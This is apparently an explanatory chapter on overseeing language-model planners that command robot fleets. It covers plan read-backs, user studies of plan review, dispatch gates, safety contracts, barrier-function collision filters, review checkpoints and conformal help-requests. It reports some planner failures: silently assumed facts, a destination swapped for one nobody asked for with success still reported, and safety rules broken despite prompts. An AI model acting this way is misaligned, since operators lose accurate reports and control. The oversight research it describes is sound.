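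### Reading the plan back to the operator

Since a parser can't tell what the operator meant, somebody has to compare the plan with the request. A read-back makes that easier by restating the plan in the operator's own terms before dispatch. For the invented plan it could run like this:

> Four walkers will search bays 1 to 8 of the north hall for people. No robot will search bays 9 to 12. Two drones will keep people and robots out of the area around the leak, which includes bays 9 to 12. Fourteen robots will wait outside. This plan assumes that "everyone" includes robots.

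Ordinary code should write as much of this summary as possible directly from the typed plan. If the planner summarizes its own work, it may describe the column it was asked for while the plan still contains a line abreast. Code can also compare the plan with the map and list the bays the plan leaves out, which is the information most likely to save the worker in bay 11. It can then use that list to highlight the four unsearched bays in colour on the operator's map.

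Assumptions are harder, because code can't tell which other meanings of "everyone" the planner could have chosen. A language model has to list them, and it may miss some. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use a web-browsing agent. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets at an aquarium. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six people noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, where residents pay a different price, and only two participants noticed that.

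With the read-back in hand, the operator or a second program can go through the original sentence piece by piece.

| Words in the request | What the plan does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "check the north hall" | Searches 8 of 12 bays | Four bays missing |
| "for people" | Looks for people | Match |
| "keep everyone away" | Keeps out people and robots | Ask whether robots count |
| "from the leak" | Guards a cordon that takes in bays 9 to 12 | Ask whether the cordon is too wide |

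It helps to check a plan for missing actions, extra actions and actions in the wrong order. *VerifyLLM* (2025) reports all three in plans written by five models for 71 instructions. Those models had 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so their error counts are weak evidence about a modern planner, but the categories still make a good checklist. The unsearched bays are missing actions, and the duplicate carrier was an extra one. A plan that led survivors out past the leak before the drones had closed it off would have its actions in the wrong order.

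The comparison has to be repeated after every correction, including automatic ones. The line abreast appeared in a replacement for a plan that had been right. *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025) tested something similar with one robot. Users asked a language model to change the robot's plan for jobs such as pouring from a jug, and they rated 4 of 24 revisions as only partly satisfying because the model had left out some changes they wanted or added others they hadn't requested. Fleet software may also drop a robot or shift a destination to avoid a conflict. Each new version needs checking against the operator's original sentence, because comparing it only with the previous version would let small departures add up.

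### Do people notice when the plan is wrong?

The obvious objection is that operators will approve any summary that sounds sensible, and a fair amount of evidence supports it.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people saw written plans for everyday errands. One errand required two currency trades, and the plan put both in a single step. The software could turn each step into only one action, so it left out one of the trades. The errand failed every time for participants who couldn't edit the plan, yet 80 to 89 percent of them said they trusted it. Letting people edit slightly improved that plan but lowered the average quality of the three plans that had been perfect. An operator who spots a mistake should therefore probably restate the request and check the new plan instead of rewriting the plan by hand.

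Putting formal rules into English doesn't guarantee that people will understand them either. Siu, Leahy and Mann (*STL*, 2023) asked 62 people whether a set of rules would always lead a robot team to win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants saw the rules as logical formulas, indented English or a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference. They chose the correct answer from three options 45 percent of the time. They were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win, but usually wrong when the rules allowed the team to lose. In a follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (*STL*, 2024), participants were right 65 percent of the time. Teaching people to check the rules in a more active way didn't help significantly, with or without feedback.

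Those participants had to imagine every path that the rules allowed. An operator who reads "no robot will search bays 9 to 12" has an easier job, because the read-back gives the consequence directly. These results are therefore evidence against showing operators rules or raw plans, but are less relevant to showing them a plain list of places.

*PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) tested whether simulating a robot's plan helps people predict if it will succeed. The simulations were built automatically from the robot's own 3D map of its surroundings. In the study, 93 people made predictions from either a video of the map or a video of the simulated robot carrying out the plan. The simulation helped significantly when a step was impossible, such as a one-armed robot trying to open a fridge while holding a mug. In those cases the video could display an error message. The simulation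 did not help significantly when every step ran but the final result might be wrong. A simulation may therefore help an operator see that walkers can't reach bay 10, but there is much weaker evidence that it would reveal that the model had misread "everyone".

Gauthier and colleagues had more success giving the simulation's results to a second language model, which compared the scene before and after each plan with the user's request. It detected, for example, that a pepper had ended up on top of a cooler instead of inside it. With up to five rounds of feedback, which also included error messages about impossible steps, the success rate of GPT-5's plans rose from 24 to 88 percent. But the checker also applied a requirement that the user hadn't stated, rejecting a correct tower of blocks because it wasn't inside a box. The checker was also GPT-5, so it could misread a request in the same way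 as the planner. Such a checker is useful for finding differences to show the operator, but it is a poor substitute for the person who knows what the request meant.

The read-back lists requirements and assumptions, and a direct test of such a list had disappointing results. In their last experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a list of this kind for an agent's finished web research. People who correctly rejected a wrong answer took about 230 seconds with the list and 271 without it. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 77 percent with the list and 73 percent without. But when people wrongly approved an answer, they were more confident with the list, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 without it.

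The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements caused this. The interface showed a tick whenever the agent's log recorded a requirement as met, even if the log was wrong. This is another reason to build the read-back from the typed plan instead of the planner's account of it, and to leave out reassuring symbols. The study was small and looked at completed work, so the effect could differ for a plan awaiting approval.

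How people check seems to matter more than whether they check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people reviewed a coding agent's work, some of which contained faults that the supplied tests didn't reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 of these faults. In 79 percent of the misses with a recorded confidence rating, they rated their confidence in their solution 4 or 5 out of 5. They had done some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of it was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code.

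Participants fixed 26 of 40 faults when they made a check aimed at a particular requirement, but only 2 of 31 when they didn't. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Participants could discover this by entering a charge with an equal refund and seeing whether the balance came to zero. Better programmers may have been more likely to choose good checks, so the checks may not explain the whole difference.

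This suggests asking the plant operator about a specific consequence, such as "Should any robot enter bays 9 to 12?", instead of a general "Approve plan?" The item-by-item comparison supplies those questions. The operator also has an advantage over most people in these studies, having written the request and knowing what it meant. But none of the studies tested someone commanding a fleet in an emergency, and close checking takes time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants took an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. An operator with people trapped inside won't have ten minutes to check a plan, so the read-back should list the unsearched bays and the doubtful "everyone" before the items that match.

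## Checking each command before a robot moves

An operator approves a plan as text, but the planner still has to turn that text into commands, and the robots and the building can change between one command and the next. Dispatch is the last point at which software can stop a bad command before a robot moves. A dispatch gate is ordinary deterministic code that accepts or refuses each command at that point.

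### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

The easiest way to give a planner rules is to write them into its prompt, the text it reads before it starts. Lima, Vinci and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Robot Control*, did this with OpenAI's o3 model as the planner for a one-armed wheeled robot. They repeated the safety-critical rules in several parts of the prompt, but on long tasks the planner still occasionally broke some of them, for example by putting an object down without checking that the table had room. The prompt also included instructions on when to check for outside events, but the planner checked irregularly, sometimes several times in a row. Repeated changes to the prompt didn't fix this.

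o3 is well behind current models, which probably follow instructions better. But a fleet sends so many commands that a small failure rate still matters. Suppose the planner in the invented chemical plant sends 600 commands in a mission, and each has a 99.9 percent chance of obeying the rules. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^600, or 45 percent.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that training is a useful first filter because it can make a model propose fewer forbidden actions, but that separate code should make the final decision. Code applies the same rule to the 600th command as to the first. It can also use facts that arose after the model received its prompt.

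### A planner that cannot move a robot

*Physical Agentic AI*, by Xinyuan Liu and colleagues, follows this division. Only the dispatch gate, called the Robot Orchestrator, can send a command to a robot.

Each robot has a skill library, a list of its skills with the conditions that must hold before it uses each one. The drone in the simulation has four skills: taking off, searching an area, reporting coordinates and landing. The rover has two, driving to a place and stopping.

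A workflow contract is a set of machine-readable rules for one kind of mission. It states which robots take part, which skills they may use and in what order, which inputs are valid, and which values will become known only during the mission. Under the "search-and-dispatch" contract, for instance, the drone must take off before it searches, and must locate the victim before the rover leaves. People write the contracts in advance, and the planner picks one and fills it in. The planner's prompt and the gate's checks come from the same file, so their rules always match.

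The gate first checks the whole plan, and the planner gets one chance to correct it. The gate checks each step again at dispatch. Each approval works only once, so the planner needs a new approval to repeat a step. If a robot attempts a step and fails, the mission stops and the system reports the failure, whereas CoMuRoS would try to replan.

Gates can also be much simpler. *Towards Agentic Robots* describes one called ROSClaw, which checks each call against speed limits and a list of permitted interfaces.

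### One command through five checks

Suppose a user asks the system to find a victim and send the rover there. The planner writes the rover's step as `navigate_to(target="victim")`. "Victim" is a placeholder, because nobody knows the victim's position yet and no prompt could include it. After the drone searches and publishes the position, the gate substitutes it for the placeholder.

| Check at dispatch | Why this command passes | What the gate would refuse |
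|---|---|---|
| Does this robot have the skill? | The rover's library includes `navigate_to` | The same command sent to the drone |
| Are the inputs valid, and do they match the request? | The user asked for the victim | Coordinates outside the operating area, or a different place from the one the user named |
| Does the contract allow this step next? | The drone has finished its search | Sending the rover before the search |
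| Is the robot in the right state? | The rover is available | A command to an unavailable rover |
| Do the values that had to wait now exist? | The drone has published a position, such as (5, 5) | A missing or corrupted position |

The rover moves only after that. In simulation, it stopped an average of 0.47 metres from the published position, about as close as in a scripted run without a language model.

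The fifth check confirms that a usable position exists, but not that the victim is there. If the drone mistakes a heap of clothes for a person and publishes valid coordinates, the command passes all five checks and the rover drives to the clothes. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, proposes four questions to settle before a physical action: whether the information about the world is reliable, whether the action is feasible, whether it satisfies the constraints, and whether investigators could later reconstruct the decision. The five checks deal mainly with the constraints, and they test the reliability of the drone's report only by rejecting obviously broken values.

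### The same planner with and without the gate

Liu and colleagues compared four conditions to separate the effect of the information given to the planner from the effect of software enforcement. All four used GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. In the first, the planner had no list of skills. In the second, it had the list and the limits of the operating area. In the third, its prompt also included the workflow rules, but nothing enforced them. The fourth used the same prompt with the gate switched on.

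They ran 20 scenarios for each of two robot pairs, 12 normal and 8 with a planted fault. For the drone and rover, four faults made a robot unavailable, two set a destination outside the operating area, and two affected the drone's report, one by corrupting the coordinates and the other by making the drone miss the victim.

The drone and rover ran live in Gazebo, a robot simulator. The 20 scenarios for the other pair, a humanoid and a four-legged robot, used the real planner and checks, but stand-in software responded in place of the robots. Only two further trials used physical robots.

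In the results, a grounded step is one that refers to skills and places that exist. A false dispatch is a step sent to a robot even though it is ungrounded or the robot's state rules it out.

| | No skill list | Skill list | Skill list and rules | Same prompt, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone and rover: grounded steps | 51% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Drone and rover: false dispatches | 53% | 23% | 23% | 0% |
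| Humanoid and quadruped: grounded steps | 9% | 91% | 97% | 97% |
| Humanoid and quadruped: false dispatches | 94% | 29% | 26% | 0% |
| Planted faults blocked, for each pair | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The skill list prevented most of the invented skills. Adding the workflow rules to the prompt did not reduce false dispatches in the drone and rover test, and made little difference in the other test. The gate stopped every false dispatch without blocking any normal scenario. Average planning time for the drone and rover rose from 2.2 to 3.0 seconds, a negligible increase compared with the time a rover needs to cross a site.

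Two in five scenarios contained a planted fault, so the 23 percent is not an estimate of how often a planner goes wrong in ordinary use. The gate also had rules for these kinds of fault, so blocking eight out of eight shows that the rules worked in a small number of cases, but not what share of real faults they would cover.

The comparison is also slightly unfair to prompting, since no prompt could have warned the planner that the drone's report would later arrive corrupted. The out-of-area destinations are a cleaner test of telling the planner about a limit versus enforcing it. In three of the conditions, the prompt gave the limits of the area, and the planner still copied the forbidden destination from the request into its plan.

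When the rules were in the prompt but not enforced, all eight faulty commands in the drone and rover test were sent, and six made a simulated robot move. Robots marked as unavailable received commands, and the rover kept driving towards a destination outside its area until the mission's 300-second time limit. The other two commands caused no motion only because the rover's navigation software rejected their malformed goals.

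The planner wrote new plans for each condition, so the gate might have had better plans to work with. Liu and colleagues ruled this out with a held-plan ablation, which changes only the enforcement. For the mocked humanoid and quadruped, they had the planner write one plan per scenario and ran the identical plans with and without the gate. False dispatches made up 9 of 35 steps (25.7 percent) without the gate and none with it.

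The two physical trials used the request "bring me the red cube". When the person stood near the humanoid, it handed over the cube. When the person was across the room, the humanoid loaded the cube onto the quadruped, and the gate kept the quadruped from leaving until loading was complete. The trials show that the design can run on real robots, but two successful deliveries provide almost no evidence of how reliably it catches faults on them.

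### The rooftop helipad

In one of the mocked scenarios, the request was to "carry the red cube to the rooftop helipad", a place that wasn't among the robots' known locations. The right response was to say so. Each planner failed in its own way:

- Without a skill list, it invented a skill that no robot had.
- With the skill list, it chose a real skill but kept the impossible destination, as in `place_on_table("rooftop_helipad")`.
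- With the workflow rules as well, it wrote `navigate_to_location("dropoff")`, replacing the helipad with a real place that nobody had asked for.

Liu and colleagues call this retrieval-induced substitution, because the planner's mistake changed as the system retrieved more information for its prompt. Software can easily catch an invented skill or an unknown place by looking it up in a list. But the command to go to "dropoff" passes that test, and the quadruped would have carried the cube to the wrong place and reported success. So a fleet owner who improves the planner's prompt and sees fewer rejected commands can't assume the planner is making fewer mistakes.

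The gate detected the substitution with its request-containment rule, which is part of the second check. Under this rule, the planner may not replace a place or object the user named just to make the plan executable. In the invented plant, the operator might ask a robot to bring a stretcher to "gate C" when the map only has gates A and B. The rule should block a command to go to gate B, because the operator may know that gate B is downwind of the leak.

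The rule needs something definite to compare. "Take it somewhere safe" names no place, so almost any destination is compatible with it. The rule also wouldn't settle what "everyone" means. Liu and colleagues tested only one small model, so their results don't show how often other models make such substitutions.

### Refusing a dangerous request before planning starts

A request can be dangerous even when every robot has the skills to carry it out. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeGate, which examines the request before the planner starts.

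A language model first lists the hazards in the task, the surroundings and the condition of the person the robot is serving, along with any important facts that are missing. Software then links each hazard to a hand-written template that states how to prevent it. Fixed rules reject the request if a severe hazard can't be prevented. They refer it to a person if a critical fact is missing, if it's unclear whether a severe hazard is preventable, or if no template fits. Otherwise they authorize the task.

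Each authorized task gets a safety contract, which contains three kinds of conditions. For the invented plant they might be:

- **Invariant**, which must always hold: no walker stands in solvent.
- **Guard**, which must hold before a particular action: the gas reading is below a set limit before a robot forces a door.
- **Abort condition**, which stops the task: a person comes within a metre of a moving arm.

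Software checks the plan against the contract and then monitors the conditions before and after each action. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor rejects every later action, so the planner can't override the halt.

On a benchmark of 230 written commands, SafeGate authorized 77 of 83 safe commands and none of 100 unsafe ones. GPT-4o, the model inside SafeGate, also authorized no unsafe commands when it decided alone, but it authorized only 43 of the safe ones. Two earlier systems rely on constraints: SELP, which authorized 26 of the unsafe commands, and RoboGuard, which authorized 39.

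SafeGate did much worse on the ambiguous commands, such as bringing someone a bottle with unknown contents. It asked for clarification on only 28 percent of them, compared with 91 percent for GPT-4o alone. Obi and colleagues say that SafeGate could resolve some of the remaining commands without asking, but acknowledge that its handling of ambiguity needs more work. An operator worried about misread intent would want a system that asks more often.

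The guarantee also has a gap, because the fixed rules can act only on the hazards and missing facts that the language model lists. If the model omits the solvent, no rule applies, and the default is to authorize the command.

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also gives a model the decision. Its gates send the camera images and the proposed action to a fast model that returns a safety score, and the software blocks any action that scores too low. In 276 simulated runs with a robot arm, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caused or risked harm in 11 percent without the system and in none with it. For the weaker GPT-6 Luna, the rate fell from 61 to 13 percent. When the gates were in use, the planners also received a written safety policy, so the gates may not account for the whole reduction.

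A model that looks at the scene can catch hazards that no rule covers. In one test without the gates, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip, which a check on skills and collisions would have missed. But the scoring model can also be wrong, as the remaining 13 percent suggests. A fleet could use both checks, letting the model veto commands but never overrule the deterministic gate's refusals.

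### Keeping robots apart whatever the plan says

A dispatch gate approves a command once, before the robot sets off. Two walkers can each have a valid command and still collide at speed halfway down the hall, much as the drones did in the star-formation test by Iannoli and colleagues. Preventing this takes software that adjusts the robots' movements many times a second.

One well-established method uses a control barrier function, a number calculated from the robots' positions and speeds that stays at or above zero as long as they are safe. For two robots, Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, use what amounts to

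h = √(2 × (a₁ + a₂) × (d − D)) − v

Here d is the distance between the robots, D is the smallest distance allowed, a₁ and a₂ are their maximum braking rates, and v is the speed at which they approach each other. The square root gives the highest approach speed from which they can still stop in time, and h is how far v is below that limit. Suppose two walkers can each brake at 1 metre per second squared and must stay 0.5 metres apart. They may approach each other at up to 2 metres per second when they are 1.5 metres apart, and at up to 1 metre per second when they are 0.75 metres apart.

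The robots' accelerations must then satisfy this condition at every moment:

rate of change of h ≥ −γ × h³

The designer chooses γ (gamma), a positive number that sets how quickly robots may use up their margin. The maximum rate at which h may shrink falls as h gets smaller, and at zero h may not shrink at all. If every pair starts with h at zero or above and the robots always satisfy the condition, h never becomes negative and no pair comes closer than D.

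A filter applies the condition by taking the accelerations that the robots' own controllers request and finding the closest set that satisfies it for every pair of robots. The filter changes nothing when the robots are far apart, and it needs no information about the mission. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the filter with four wheeled robots that had to swap places across a rectangle. The three small ones steered around the large one, which couldn't brake as hard.

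The Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses such a filter to protect up to 20 small robots from code that outside researchers upload. *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium* (Pickem, Wang and colleagues, 2016) explains that because the robots run around the clock, even a small chance of a collision would become a near-certainty. A language-model planner poses a similar problem, since nobody can inspect all its possible commands in advance. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, compares ways of using language models to coordinate several machines and concludes that, of these, only a certified filter around the model offers a real safety guarantee today.

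The guarantee depends on the robots always being able to satisfy the condition, which may be impossible in a crowd. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can happen with just three robots. Suppose two robots approach a third from opposite sides. The formula for each of them paired with the middle robot assumes that the middle robot can use its full braking power, but it can't brake in both directions at once. All three pairs can therefore have a positive h even though two of the robots are certain to come too close.

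Wu and colleagues also simulated a warehouse with eight robots and four people who ignored them. Even with a filter that worked out the right limits for each type of robot and load, something came closer than a required distance in 20 to 40 percent of episodes, and in 70 percent with 32 robots. Without a filter, this happened in every episode. Most of these intrusions were small, and the deepest typically cut the required distance by 10 to 17 percent. A designer could therefore reduce the danger by setting the distance wider than necessary.

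A filter also needs correct figures for each robot. When Wu and colleagues added robots or loads that their handwritten tables didn't cover, violations occurred in 89 to 100 percent of episodes. Giving every unlisted item the most cautious values in the table cut this to between 17 and 28 percent, though the robots made fewer deliveries. That seems a sensible default for a machine that arrives at the plant halfway through a rescue, unless it brakes worse than anything in the table. The filter needs correct positions too. *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (Luo, Sun and Kapoor, 2019) allows for errors in measurement and movement, but its guarantee holds only with a chosen probability.

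Robots can also be safe but stuck. For example, two robots that meet in a doorway may both stop and wait forever, a problem Wang and colleagues left unsolved. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, rule out such deadlocks by designing in advance which robots tend to give way. Their method covers robots in straight corridors that cross at one place, and they have tested it only in simulation. Until a more general method works, the operator's screen should flag any robot that has stopped without finishing its task.

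### Bad commands that pass every check

Apart from the scoring model's judgements, all these gates depend on rules that people write and can get wrong. Liu and colleagues don't know how well handwritten contracts will work as skill libraries grow. When the planner's prompt and the gate use the same file, a mistake in it, such as listing the walkers as sealed against solvent, affects both.

A robot can also fail while carrying out an approved command. In one test by Lima and colleagues, the planner chose a permitted action, picking up a screwdriver, but the planned movement would have driven the arm into the table, so a person pressed the emergency stop. A gate that checks only the command "pick up the screwdriver" would allow it. Zhu and colleagues pause long skills for another check before the gripper opens or the robot pours something, but they don't monitor other hazards during a skill.

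Valid commands can also serve the wrong goal. The gate would approve every command in the invented plan that left out bays 9 to 12, and the barrier functions would keep the walkers from colliding. The gate checks only the commands it receives, so it would not detect that no robot had been sent to bay 11. A contract could require a search of all 12 bays before the mission may end, but somebody would have to write that rule before knowing that the planner would omit four of them.

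## Choosing which steps need a person's authorization

An operator might catch mistakes that pass the dispatch gate, such as the missing bays, but nobody can authorize all 600 commands in the invented mission one by one. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex environments* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner for a simulated fleet with and without a person verifying its output. Planning took an average of 15.2 seconds with the person and 2.5 seconds without. If each authorization added the same 13 seconds or so, 600 of them would take more than two hours.

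Somebody therefore has to decide before the mission which steps will wait at a checkpoint for a person and which will go ahead.

### Five places for a checkpoint

The table compares the options for the invented plant. The request counts are also invented, except for the 27, which is 600 commands multiplied by a help rate from one of the experiments below.

| Checkpoint | Requests per mission | A mistake it could catch | A mistake it could miss |
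|---|---|---|---|
| The whole plan, once | 1 | No robot will search bays 9 to 12 | A later plan that drops bay 7 |
| Each phase | 4 | The way out for survivors runs past the leak | A wrong assignment within a phase |
| Each irreversible action | 10 | A robot is about to force a door with vapour behind it | A bay that nobody searches |
| Exceptions only | 27 | A walker can't find a way into bay 10 | Anything the software doesn't notice |
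| Any change of goal or scope | 3 | Walkers leave the search to guard the leak | A first plan that was already wrong |

Having a person approve the whole plan at once takes the fewest requests and suits the read-back. Scout AI's Fury system works this way. But a planner like the one in CoMuRoS replans when something fails, so the operator who approved the first plan may never see later ones.

Stopping between phases lets the operator use what the robots have found. The operator can't sensibly approve a route for leading survivors out before knowing where the survivors are. Once a walker has found the worker in bay 11, the operator can check a specific route against the position of the leak. Each phase should therefore end when the robots are expected to have found something important, even if some phases are much longer than others.

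Someone has to list the irreversible actions, and the names of the skills aren't enough to identify them. Opening a door is harmless in most of the plant but can't be undone if there is vapour behind it, so the list could count any door as irreversible until a sensor has checked the other side. In a trial with real robots, Chen and colleagues gave the operator even more control over one such action. A four-legged robot walked up to a leaking tank while sending live video, and the operator then triggered the "fix" skill, which made the robot seal the hole with its foot.

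Software can compare typed plans to detect many changes of goal or scope without a person's help. It can stop the mission if a bay disappears from the plan or if too few robots are still searching. It should always compare against the plan the operator approved.

These checkpoints work well together. Approving the whole plan, the irreversible actions and the changes of scope would take 14 requests in the invented mission. Whether each request is worth making depends on how much time it takes and what it is likely to prevent.

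### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that a step has a probability p of being wrong and would then cause a loss L. Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. A review costs c in the operator's attention and D in delay, and the operator catches a wrong step with probability q. The expected cost with a review is therefore c + D + p × (1 − q) × L. That is lower than p × L when

p × q × L > c + D

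The left side is the review's value, and the right side is its cost. The table uses invented figures, with p at 3 percent and c + D at $50.

| Step | q | L | Value of review | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One walker moves to a bay | 0.70 | $200 | $4.20 | No |
| The same command goes to 20 robots | 0.70 | $4,000 | $84 | Yes |
| The same 20 robots, with a less careful reviewer | 0.39 | $4,000 | $47 | No |
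| One robot forces a door | 0.70 | $20,000 | $420 | Yes |

The second row assumes that one mistake makes all 20 moves wrong and that the operator can catch it with one look. With these figures, review becomes worthwhile when the command goes to 12 robots. If the planner sends 20 different commands, the operator has to read each of them, so c rises with the number of robots and the advantage of review shrinks. An operator's time is therefore best spent checking for common-cause failures.

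The third row shows how much the value of a review depends on the reviewer. It uses 0.39, the overall share of hidden faults that people fixed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. With targeted checks, they fixed 65 percent, and at that rate the review would be worth $78. Asking a specific question can therefore be enough to make a checkpoint worth its cost.

Delay is often the easiest of the drawbacks to reduce. The planner can send its request about the door while the tracked machine is still driving towards it, and the other 19 robots can keep working during the wait. But with someone trapped inside, D could also be the largest number in the calculation, so a 13-second wait may be acceptable when a five-minute wait is not.

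The rule treats each step separately, and errors don't stay separate. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a formula for the average cost per action when an agent takes a share a of its actions without review:

T(a) = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + β × a)

Let h be the expected harm from one unreviewed action, c the cost of reviewing it, and β (beta) how quickly harm grows as unreviewed errors feed into other unreviewed actions. If h is greater than c, a person should review everything. If h is smaller than c and β is above zero, the share of actions to leave unreviewed that minimizes total cost is (c − h) ÷ (2 × β × h), up to a maximum of 1. With β at 1.5, that share is 78 percent when h is 30 percent of c, but only 8 percent when h is 80 percent of c. In the second case, most actions should be reviewed even though each review costs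 more than the expected harm from one unreviewed action in isolation.

The formula assumes that a review catches every error, and Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. The formula still helps in deciding what to review. If a planner updates the map that all its later commands use, the loss L should include the damage those commands could do.

An overseer will have trouble estimating p for rare mistakes, and many people would refuse to assign a value to a life. For actions that could kill someone, it makes more sense to require authorization every time and work on getting the answer quickly. The rule also leaves out the harm done when an operator rejects a correct step, which could be serious if that step would have rescued someone.

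### Robots that call for help

When a person handles only exceptions, the robots work until something triggers a request for that person. The simplest trigger is a failed action. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REPAIR that works this way. Two robots collected rubbish in a mock home, one picking up objects with an arm and the other carrying them away in a box. After each action, the software reported success or failure to OpenAI's o3, which could then try again or call for help. If it called for help, a person operated the arm remotely and told o3 in ordinary language what had changed, so that it could take the change into account when planning the next steps.

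Each of the 12 participants had 25 minutes to collect six items. With help on request, they averaged 1.6 items, compared with 2.7 when they operated both robots themselves throughout. Without help, the robots collected nothing. Sometimes the arm dropped an object, the system didn't register the drop, and the robot kept trying to detect the object.

The difference between 1.6 and 2.7 wasn't statistically significant, but a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference. Overall workload didn't differ significantly either. Everyone completed the three conditions in the same order, starting with full remote control, so practice or tiredness could have affected the results.

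Getting help didn't always solve the problem. Some participants answered a request with written instructions when the robot needed someone to take over the arm. In other cases, the person made a mistake with the controls and the two robots collided. An operator who has just switched from a map of 20 robots to the controls of one arm might well make a similar mistake.

Hasegawa and colleagues did not study in detail what happens when the system misjudges whether an action failed. This is the most important gap for a fleet that calls a person only when it detects a problem. The walker with dust on its lens, for example, wrongly reports that its search succeeded, so the fleet does not call anyone.

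A system can also ask a person when two agents disagree. In *HMCF* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a central language model assigned tasks, and each robot had its own agent that checked whether the robot could do them. If the central model and a robot's agent disagreed while reassigning a task, the system asked a person. The researchers tested this on 50 simulated tasks in settings such as a house and a restaurant, running each task ten times.

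| Version | Tasks completed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Robots' own checks and a person | 92.4% | 15.0 |
| Robots' own checks, no person | 88.2% | 17.0 |
| Neither | 76.6% | 24.2 |

The human supervisor added 4.2 percentage points, although the conditions were favourable. The supervisor was an expert who could answer only yes or no, once, and every answer was correct. The robots' own checks added 11.6 points without taking any of the supervisor's time, so they should come first. But all the agents used GPT-4o, and if they all interpret "everyone" as including robots, they won't disagree, so the operator won't hear about it.

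### Setting the threshold for asking

A robot needs to ask for help before it takes an irreversible action, because asking after the action has failed is too late. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that can make a robot do this, using practice missions to set the level of uncertainty at which it asks. Wang, He and Kantaros (2024) were the first to apply the method to teams of robots that take instructions in ordinary language, with a system called S-ATLAS, which they present in *Safe Task Planning for Language-Instructed Multi-Robot Systems using Conformal Prediction*.

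In S-ATLAS, the robots take turns choosing their next action from a fixed list, and a language model gives every action on the list a score. A high score doesn't mean that the action is likely to be right, because language models can be confidently wrong. The designers therefore calibrate the scores in four steps:

1. They collect practice missions for which they know the correct action at every step.
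2. For each mission, they find the lowest score that the model gave to any correct action.
3. They sort these lowest scores and choose one of them as the threshold.
4. In a real mission, each robot lists every action that scores above the threshold. If there is only one, the robot takes it. If there are several, it asks for help.

Suppose the designers have 19 practice missions and want the robots' lists to include every correct action in at least 90 percent of missions. They find the lowest score given to a correct action in each practice mission, then use the second-lowest of those 19 scores, say 0.22, as the cutoff for the lists. If the real mission is the same kind as the practice ones, its own lowest score is equally likely to fall in any of 20 positions among theirs. It is below 0.22 in only two of those positions, so there is a 90 percent chance that every correct action makes the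 list. The robots then either take the correct action or show it to a person as one of the choices.

When the scores from M practice missions are ranked from lowest to highest, the threshold is the score at position α × (M + 1), with the position rounded down. Here α (alpha) is the accepted failure rate. A 99 percent success target (α = 0.01) needs at least 99 practice missions, because with fewer the position rounds down to zero.

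Wang and colleagues tested teams of up to 15 simulated robots on household jobs, such as delivering a tomato to the sink. With GPT-3.5 and a 90 percent success target, the robots succeeded 94.6 percent of the time and requested help on 4.4 percent of decisions. With a 95 percent target, they succeeded 96.6 percent of the time and requested help on 8.1 percent of decisions. Robots using weaker models needed help more often. With Llama 2, a small model from Meta, they requested it on 25 percent of decisions at the 90 percent target.

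Before asking a person, S-ATLAS can also have the robots choose again in a different order. In one mission, a bottle of water was inside a closed fridge, and the first robot had two options above the threshold, going to the bottle and going to the fridge. When another robot chose first, only going to the fridge was above the threshold. Changing the order worked in two of the five cases the researchers tried.

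An earlier method called KnowNo, designed for one robot, can also handle a team by treating it as a single robot that does several things at once. With 28 possible actions each, three robots have 21,952 combinations for the model to score at every step. S-ATLAS needs only 84 scores because the robots take turns. In a comparison with two robots, using Llama 3 and a 90 percent target, S-ATLAS needed help on 8 percent of decisions, compared with 30 percent for KnowNo.

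Researchers have since extended the approach. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) uses conformal prediction in training the language models that plan for robots, and *CommCP* (2026) applies it to the messages that agents send each other.

The success guarantee in S-ATLAS depends on several assumptions, and the invented plant would break all of them:

- The real mission comes from the same mix of situations as the practice missions. Few fire services have 19 comparable explosions to practise on.
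- Every robot carries out every skill without error.
- The robots know their surroundings in advance, and nothing changes.
- The person always gives the right answer.

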